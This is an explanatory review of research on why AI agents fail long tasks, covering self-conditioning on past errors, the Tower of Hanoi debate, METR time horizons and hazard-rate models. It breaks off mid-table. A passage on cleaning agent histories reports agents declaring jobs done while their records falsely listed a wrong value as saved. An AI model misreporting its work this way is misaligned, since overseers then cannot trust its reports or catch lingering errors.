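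The researchers confirmed this by scoring each turn on whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An inherited error therefore counts only once, and a falling score means the model is making new errors.

Models might do worse because the context gets longer, whatever it contains, or because it contains their own mistakes. To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

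Larger models handled long tasks better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as more errors were planted in the history, and larger size did not reduce this effect. This fits the explanation that the models were continuing a familiar pattern, and it is hard to explain by unfamiliar input alone.

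However, self-conditioning can't have caused the 15-turn limit, because that limit concerns the first mistake, and until then a model has no errors of its own to copy. The longer context is a more likely cause. The totals also get larger, typically reaching the hundreds by turn 100, which may make the additions slightly harder. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models a similar decline in written reasoning, with a per-step error rate that rises linearly from a base level as depth increases, even if every earlier step was right. Over the measured range of up to 60 steps, this rise makes success fall only modestly faster. The paper also reports that an error at one step raises the chance of an error at the next.

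Developers train thinking models with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not protect its accuracy from earlier errors in this way. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may teach a model to aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Another reason they suggest is that the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, so the model thinks about each turn afresh.

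The researchers read the thinking models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. The models may therefore have avoided self-conditioning by ignoring those answers, without noticing the mistakes in them. This works for a running sum, because all the words are still available and a model can recompute the sum from them. It would work less well for an agent that has deleted the wrong file, because ignoring the mistake doesn't restore the file.

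Removing older history also helped ordinary models. Gemma3-12B, for example, kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns. This approach suits only tasks in which the latest total contains everything the model needs. Telling models to check the previous total before continuing had mixed results. It helped Gemma3 models in the early turns but used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

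Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. These figures are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

| Model | Steps in a single turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six steps. Under the simple formula, an 80% success rate over 2,176 steps corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, and the same rate over 432 steps to about one in 2,000. A network could in principle add many numbers in parallel, so the additions may not be truly sequential steps. The researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which probably have to be done in sequence, and found a similar pattern.

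### Reasoning or execution?

A few months before this study, in June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, the models failed completely, and they used fewer tokens on the puzzles that were too hard for them. The researchers drew a much gloomier conclusion than this study did, interpreting the results as a basic limit on reasoning.

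Sinha and colleagues disagreed. They argued that the models must have known the correct procedure, because they followed it for many moves before slipping, and that they failed in executing it. Such failures could look like a collapse because a tower of N disks needs 2^N − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles the length. A model that made one error in a thousand moves would solve the 8-disk puzzle 77% of the time, the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time, even though its reasoning was no worse on the larger puzzles.

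Critics also attacked the tests themselves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the models ran up against limits on the length of their output. This objection depends on how much a model has to write. At the comment's rate of ten tokens per move (corrected from five), solving the ten-disk puzzle would take about 10,000 tokens if the model listed the moves once, but about five million if it rewrote the entire list at every step. The drop in token use also counts against this explanation, since a model that ran out of space would have used more tokens on the larger puzzles. It might still have stopped early because it predicted that the full answer would be too long.

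A stronger criticism concerns the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some versions Apple used have no solution, so no model could have passed them. The Apple researchers replied that performance on this puzzle had already collapsed early.

The Apple researchers also defended their finding that performance did not meaningfully improve when they gave the models the algorithm and left them only the moves to carry out. This was true of the Tower of Hanoi and of a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping. If the models had failed because they lacked a plan, giving them one should have helped. The researchers describe the result as a limitation in executing logical steps. So both sides accept that the models fail at execution, but they disagree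 about whether this shows that the models can't really reason.

Length cannot explain all of the results. Checker Jumping needs fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi, but the models collapsed on it earlier. Some moves must be harder than others, either because the rules are harder to check or because the models have seen the puzzle less often. The execution account seems right for the Tower of Hanoi. For the other puzzles, it still has to explain the much higher error rate per move, which may come from poor reasoning about each move.

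### Inherited errors in longer tasks

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write the number of records so far, do a small sum and say whether it had seen the record's code before. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's lines to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count appeared before each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

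Every count after the altered line was wrong, but only because it inherited the error in that line. The model added one correctly each time, so it made no further errors under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used for single turns.

In Serval's other results, error rates rose partly because the questions got harder. Mistakes in recognising old codes became about six times as frequent after step 200, but codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier could only reappear late in a run. The model missed codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier no more often than before. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each record made the count fail in every run, and so did adding a list of the codes already seen, which was meant to help.

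In a stricter test, Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next. One wrong number would make the final code wrong. On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 logged runs there never produced one, though some of these were abandoned development runs. The 62% success rate among completed runs implies an accuracy of about 99.75% per call.

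In the failed runs, the model passed on a wrong number, and the error spread through all the later calls. The tools themselves made no mistakes. Success depended most on the model being able to see its own earlier reasoning. When Pai and Xian removed that reasoning, the success rate collapsed. When they moved the same text into the model's visible messages, the model still failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. Pai and Xian had removed the notes the model was working from, while Sinha and colleagues removed old answers it no longer needed. That difference matters because the collapse otherwise seems to contradict the finding that models do better when they can't see their past.

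Inherited errors are also common in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data-analysis sessions in which later questions build on earlier results. Errors specific to long sessions ranged from 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 to 69% for the worst model. In the largest group of these errors, the agent's work on the current turn was correct but relied on a wrong earlier result.

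### New errors in agents

Earlier errors are correlated with later ones in almost every dataset, but it is harder to show that the earlier errors cause the later ones. The software agents mentioned above went wrong about 13 times as often after a wrong step as after a correct one. Wang and colleagues cite a similar pattern for an early coding agent built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

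Differences in difficulty can produce such a pattern even if one error doesn't affect the next. In the earlier example, half the tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 2%. Across all the tasks, the error rate is 1.0% after a correct step and 1.9% after an error, because most errors happen in the hard tasks. The gaps in real agents are much larger, but real tasks also differ much more in difficulty, and a single task can contain a difficult stretch.

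*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) considers agents that fail at a programming task and try again with the failed attempt still in view. If attempts were independent, three of them should have solved 98.6% of tasks in a standard benchmark, but the agents solved 81.2%. Yang explains the gap with a model in which the error rate is 7.1 times as high after a failed attempt. However, that ratio comes from fitting the model to the data, and tasks of unequal difficulty would also leave a gap. For example, an agent that can never solve a certain fifth of the tasks can't get past 80%, however many independent attempts it makes.

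*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) addresses part of the difficulty by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. In the study, 22 models each attempted 108 realistic office and programming tasks three times. Lee calls a tool "canonical" for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it. After a model called a non-canonical tool, the chance that its next call was also non-canonical rose by 22.7 percentage points, to more than double the usual rate. When a model succeeded in some runs of a task and failed in others, the successful and failed runs looked alike in the first half and diverged only towards the end.

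Wang and colleagues count this among the few results that support a causal claim. The evidence for a gradual departure is good, but an unusual call is not necessarily an error. Agents also often use the same tool several times in a row, so a detour of three calls to one unusual tool would look like two cases of one deviation causing the next. The comparison also doesn't hold the situation within a run fixed, so an unexpected response from a website could lead to several unusual calls, all of them sensible.

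Planted errors avoid these problems because the experimenter decides where they occur. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) placed a failed tool call and its error message in the context of six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). The probability of repeating the failed call, out of four possible calls, rose from 6% to 54%, although one would expect the error message to discourage it.

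Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to isolate the effect of the call's own text. That text accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying the call in their context. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt altogether made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent, because a model that always picks its most likely action will do the same thing again in the same context. These models are tiny by current standards, and the copying effect was weaker in the larger ones.

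Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks by reading annotated agent failures and picking out cases in which an agent repeated its mistakes until it failed. They estimate that such cases make up about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general research questions, 33% on a simulated web shop, and 48% on a simulated household. But an agent that doesn't know how to do something will also fail at it repeatedly, so the percentages show how common this pattern is but little about what causes it.

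### Cleaning the record

If old mistakes in the context cause new ones, deleting or correcting them seems likely to help. This works in the running-sum task because a wrong total exists only in the conversation. But an agent's mistakes also change files, databases and bookings, and editing the context doesn't undo those changes.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this with two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They stopped other agents partway through a planning task, after each had saved a wrong value, and let one of the two models continue from there. In some runs they added a note that named the mistake and gave the correct value. The models then got 66% of the next targets right, compared with 51% after a note of the same length that contained no information. In other runs they rewrote the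 record to show that the agent had saved the correct value, but left the wrong value in the system. The models then got 44% of the next targets right, compared with 50% when the record was unchanged.

Both edits showed the model the correct value, so a model that only copied what it saw should have done well with either. The rewritten record probably did harm because it indicated that nothing was left to fix. The edits also differed in other ways, such as who appeared to be speaking, and most runs reached the 24-step limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness.

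A second experiment varied the database as well as the record. After an agent made a change, the researchers either kept or undid it, then showed the next model a message reporting success or failure. Models completed more tasks when the message matched the database. When the change had been undone, a false success message reduced the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change had been kept, the same message raised the share from 38% to 49%. In the dataset that supplied the researchers' planning tasks, 1,074 runs ended with the agent declaring the job done. In 393 of those, the system still held a wrong value that the agent's record listed as successfully saved.

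A fresh start doesn't help with a task beyond the agent's ability either. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) gave agents a clean context in the middle of difficult programming tasks. The agents failed in different ways but did not succeed more often. One of 20 attempts succeeded without the clean context and none of 20 with it. With so few successes, the experiment couldn't detect a moderate benefit, but it does rule out old mistakes as the main obstacle.

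### Tests that allow no second chance

The experiments that best isolate self-conditioning are also the least like ordinary work. In the running-sum task, each turn has one right answer, and a run counts as failed from the first wrong total, even if the model returns to the right total a turn later. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this measure leaves out self-correction. They add that real tasks often have several correct plans, that some actions are harder than others, and that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on real ones.

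Agents do recover from errors in less artificial settings. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents that browsed websites and operated desktop programs. The agents resolved 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. The web-browsing agent, which ran on GPT-5, resolved only a third of its errors, while the desktop agents resolved up to two-thirds of theirs. In 172 cases the agent showed no sign of noticing the error and got past it by continuing with the task.

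Duan and colleagues also found that agents that had recovered from one error could do better when the same type of error came up again. Some tasks may make every error easy to fix. An agent could also learn from an error message what a website expects, and that information stays in the context along with the mistake. The running-sum experiment planted only uncorrected errors, which give a model a different pattern to continue than errors followed by corrections.

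## How long a task can AI agents finish reliably?

Most work is more forgiving than the running-sum task. A programmer who breaks something and fixes it an hour later has still done the job. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, scores agents on the finished result, so they can make mistakes as long as they correct them. It reports an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes with a set probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

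### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues put together 170 tasks for the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Working out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, and writing a program to do it, takes about an hour. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take up to thirty hours.

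The researchers timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks without usable timings, they estimated the length.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six runs), and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

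p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted parameters. A task with t = h has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which is h × (1/4)^(1/β) for 80%.

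GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its 80% horizon is 25 minutes, according to METR's report as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 90% chance of completing a nine-minute task and a 24% chance of completing a nine-hour one.

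Success falls more gradually with task length than the formula p^n predicts. Under that formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was between a sixth and a quarter. A mix of easy and hard tasks would have this effect. In the earlier example with equal numbers of each, the 80% horizon was 23 steps, about a fifth of the 50% horizon of about 111.

### Whose hours?

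A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. The horizon also doesn't count steps. One agent might finish a two-hour task in twenty actions and another in two hundred, so we can't convert a horizon into a per-step error rate without a record of the runs.

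METR also doesn't count a series of unconnected tasks as one long task. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. But errors still compound for a customer who needs all thousand problems solved correctly, and the time horizon does not measure the chance of getting them all right.

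A task's measured length depends heavily on who is timed. METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, a job that takes a newcomer two hours would take an experienced maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

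### From two seconds to twelve hours

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 50 minutes | |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 h 17 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

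The figures for GPT-2 and o3 come from Kwa and colleagues. The 50-minute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a review of their paper on the blog emptysqua.re. That was the longest horizon when METR first published its results in March 2025. METR has since changed its set of tasks and corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240), and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Growth has been faster since, and Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives a doubling time of about four months for METR's later data. Horizons grow eightfold in a year if they double every four months, and a little more than threefold if they double every seven.

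Some of this growth came from better recovery from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 failures compared with GPT-4's 8, though the tasks it failed at were harder.

By early 2026 the test was running short of tasks hard enough to measure the best agents. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after joining METR, Cotra called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already been measured at about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably.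 Because it always failed so few tasks, it is hard to tell from the data where its success rate drops below half, so the interval around the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR (2026) expanded its test suite to 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, so that it could measure longer time horizons. Even 31 soon proved too few. In May 2026, when METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

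METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. The agents did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

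### Why there is no 99% horizon

Anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs more than an 80% chance of success. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa explains that some jobs are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, and that existing tests can't measure a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR has in total. Even then, an agent that succeeded 99% of the time would fail only about three of the 300.

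Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks with almost no faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect agent would score 98% at every length, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them.

An estimate of the 99% horizon depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. For GPT-5, the logistic curve gives about 30 seconds, while the formula p^n, set to the same 50% horizon, gives two minutes. If one task in fifty fails for a reason unrelated to its length, such as an ambiguous instruction, no task is short enough for 99% reliability. Reaching an hour would take about seven doublings from 30 seconds, but about five from two minutes.

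METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. The similar growth rates are weaker evidence than they appear. Kwa points out that a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit the data at its top and bottom separately, so an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

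The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can recognise the tasks it always completes can delegate work far longer than its 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Otherwise, about one in three of the tasks they delegate at this length will fail however many times they retry.

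The same pattern appears across METR's whole dataset. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if the fitted probabilities were right and the runs independent, an agent's runs at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. An agent's success therefore depends much more on the particular task, and less on luck within a run, than the fitted curve implies.

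### Do the statistics hold up?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data, and required only that difficulty never fall as time increases. The spline predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach did.

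The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute ones. Elsewhere it is close to a straight line. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and changes little for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the spline may flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, where METR's 228 tasks end.

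The human times are another possible source of error. METR leaves out failed human attempts and uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of its tasks that have no valid timing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

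An error that makes every task look twice as long doesn't change the doubling time, because it doubles every horizon and leaves the ratios between them the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can alter the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't rule out. If so, those tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional, and horizons have grown faster than the chart indicates. Kwa mentions a colleague's related concern that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, which could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

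The limitations Kwa lists mostly concern how well the tasks represent other work. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen. In a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although higher-priced jobs presumably take longer. AI companies also train their models heavily on problems that a program can grade, and METR's tasks are of this kind, so the results probably overstate the models' abilities. Kwa and colleagues had scored tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance was improving at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

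It is still unclear how long the growth will continue. Moss fitted four trends to METR's data. All four matched the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

It's also unclear what a horizon of several months would mean. Cotra argues that people nearly always divide a year's work into smaller pieces, so few jobs are year-long tasks in the way that fixing one bug is a one-hour task. If every large project could be split up, agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because the people on a project rely on an understanding of the whole project that isn't in their written plans. Dividing six months of work cleanly enough for people without that understanding might take two months.

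### Horizons in real workplaces

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents succeeded without help on 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. GPT-5's curve on METR's test gives a success rate of about 45% for a three-hour task, so OpenAI's agents did roughly as well on real work as GPT-5 had done on the benchmark more than a year earlier.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, are badly misleading. Naam estimates what METR's method would give for recent models by converting their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For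 the most capable models available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam answers several objections. One is that the index may be a poor basis for the comparison. This is a serious problem for the 26.7-hour figure, which nobody has measured. That figure is well above METR's 16-hour limit and implies a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, because 50% horizons are typically four to six times as long as 80% horizons. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain part of the larger ratios, but not the factors of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with their own converted scores. Naam complains that Anthropic has published much less of this kind of data.

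The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Some requests at work can't be completed as described, perhaps because a file is missing or the request contradicts itself. METR's suite should contain few such tasks, since most of its times come from people who succeeded. If 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. That cuts its 80% horizon to about a fifth, assuming its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does. If 19% are impossible, the horizon falls to about a fortieth, enough to explain the whole gap between the benchmark and OpenAI's figure. Nobody has shown that the true share is that high. A human colleague might also have completed some of these tasks by asking a question, in which case the agent's failure is real.

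Part of the gap could also come from how people measure task length. If OpenAI's staff judged tasks by how long they would need themselves, their estimates are closer to a maintainer's time than to a contractor's. By METR's ratio, contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so OpenAI's 12 minutes would correspond to between one and nearly four hours for a contractor. The gap would then shrink from a factor of 33 to between 2 and 7.

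Naam also argues that progress at work is slower than the charts suggest, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. But the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests faster progress. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, that rise means the 50% horizon almost quadrupled in about eight months, doubling roughly every four. That is close to METR's recent rate, provided that people were delegating similar tasks in both periods. Both findings could be right if long tasks fail mostly because they are difficult, which a better model can overcome, while many short ones fail for lack of information or access, which it can't. The 80% horizon would then hardly move, even as agents completed more of the long tasks.

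## Does the risk of failure stay constant through a task?

METR's curves give an agent's chance of success at each task length, but they don't show why agents fail longer tasks more often. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the simplest explanation, that the agent's risk of failing is the same for each minute the task would take a person. Later analyses concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Both conclusions come from comparing short tasks with long ones, not from tracking the risk within a single run.

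### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. If the hazard rate is a constant h per minute, the chance of getting through t minutes is exp(−ht). This halves every ln(2)/h minutes, as the amount of a radioactive substance does. The 50% time horizon, T50, is then the agent's half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

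S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50).

If the risk of failure stays constant through a task, the chance of success follows the formula p^n, with n counting the minutes a human would need instead of the number of steps. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting S(t) = p and taking logarithms gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

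T_p = T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

For 80% success the multiplier is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten.

The model also predicts that the 99% horizon must double about six times to reach the present 50% horizon. Users would wait nearly four years for that reliability at the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured, or two years at the more recent doubling time of about four months.

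Ord compared the model with METR's original results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the model's prediction of 0.322, given the noise in the data. Across six agents, the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, even though it has one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison but called for one.

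The model also explained why the 50% and 80% horizons had been growing at the same rate. If developers halve the hazard rate every seven months, every horizon doubles every seven months. But horizons grow at the same rate under any curve that keeps its shape while stretching along the time axis, so the equal growth rates aren't evidence for a constant hazard rate in particular.

### Chains of subtasks

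Ord took the fit as indirect evidence about how agents fail. Suppose a task consists of many subtasks, the agent has to succeed at all of them, and longer tasks contain more of them. If each subtask carries the same independent risk of failure, the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. This chance doesn't depend on how finely one divides the task, so an hour's work is as likely to succeed whether one treats it as a single task or as six ten-minute tasks.

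On this account, failing one subtask means failing the whole task, so Ord concluded that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. A constant hazard rate would also mean that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has been working. Ord called this surprising in a reasoning agent, since it might be expected to learn about the task as it works.

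People seemed to do better than the constant-hazard model predicts. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to 25% at three hours, 12.5% at six and about 6% at twelve. Their actual rate at twelve hours was above 20%.

Ord suggested that people might be better than agents at correcting failed subtasks. The human curve might also combine people of different ability, which would slow its fall even if each person had a constant hazard rate. In a footnote, Ord added that tasks of unequal difficulty could likewise slow the fall of the agents' curves.

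### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change with length:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

The scale parameter λ is the task length at which the success rate has fallen to about 37%. With shape parameter κ, the hazard rate at length t is (κ/λ)(t/λ)^(κ−1). This rate is constant when κ is 1, as in Ord's model. It rises with length when κ is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls when κ is below 1. If κ is 0.6, for example, the hazard rate drops by 24% each time the length doubles.

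Hamilton found κ below 1 for every agent. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading agents and about 0.37 for humans. Newer and larger models had longer horizons because λ had grown, while κ showed no clear trend. Hamilton compared the difference between humans and agents to Peto's paradox, the observation that whales have far more cells than people but don't get proportionally more cancer, probably because their bodies correct cellular errors better. Similarly, people might be better than agents at correcting errors during long tasks.

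Hamilton was cautious about this interpretation. There is little data, especially for older models that failed almost immediately. Long tasks also tend to be difficult, so the curves can't separate the effect of time from that of difficulty. The Weibull curve also fitted no better than METR's logistic curve. Each fitted better for seven models, and the logistic curve did slightly better in a combined analysis.

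The results nevertheless changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. Ord was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

A falling hazard rate makes agents better at very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse at very short ones. People differ from agents with the same 50% horizon in the same way: they do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. For example, if κ is 0.37 for a person and 0.6 for an agent, the person succeeds 14% of the time on tasks sixteen times as long as their shared horizon, and the agent 3%. On tasks a sixteenth of the horizon, the person succeeds 78% of the time and the agent 88%.

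People fail a surprising number of short tasks. According to METR (2026), the people it timed often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Such failures would lower the human curve for short tasks and lower κ, however well people correct their mistakes.

Claude Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord. It had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which a lower κ, closer to that of humans, would explain. But Hamilton's fit gave it a κ like other agents' and a λ like humans'. Ord suspected there was too little data on any single model to say much about the shape of its curve.

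### GPT-5 as a worked example

METR reported a 50% horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A constant hazard rate would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. For the Weibull curve, the ratio of the two horizons satisfies

(25/137)^κ = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322,

which gives κ = 0.67. The table compares three curves with the same 50% horizon. The Weibull and logistic curves also share the 80% horizon.

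| Task length | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, κ = 0.67 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
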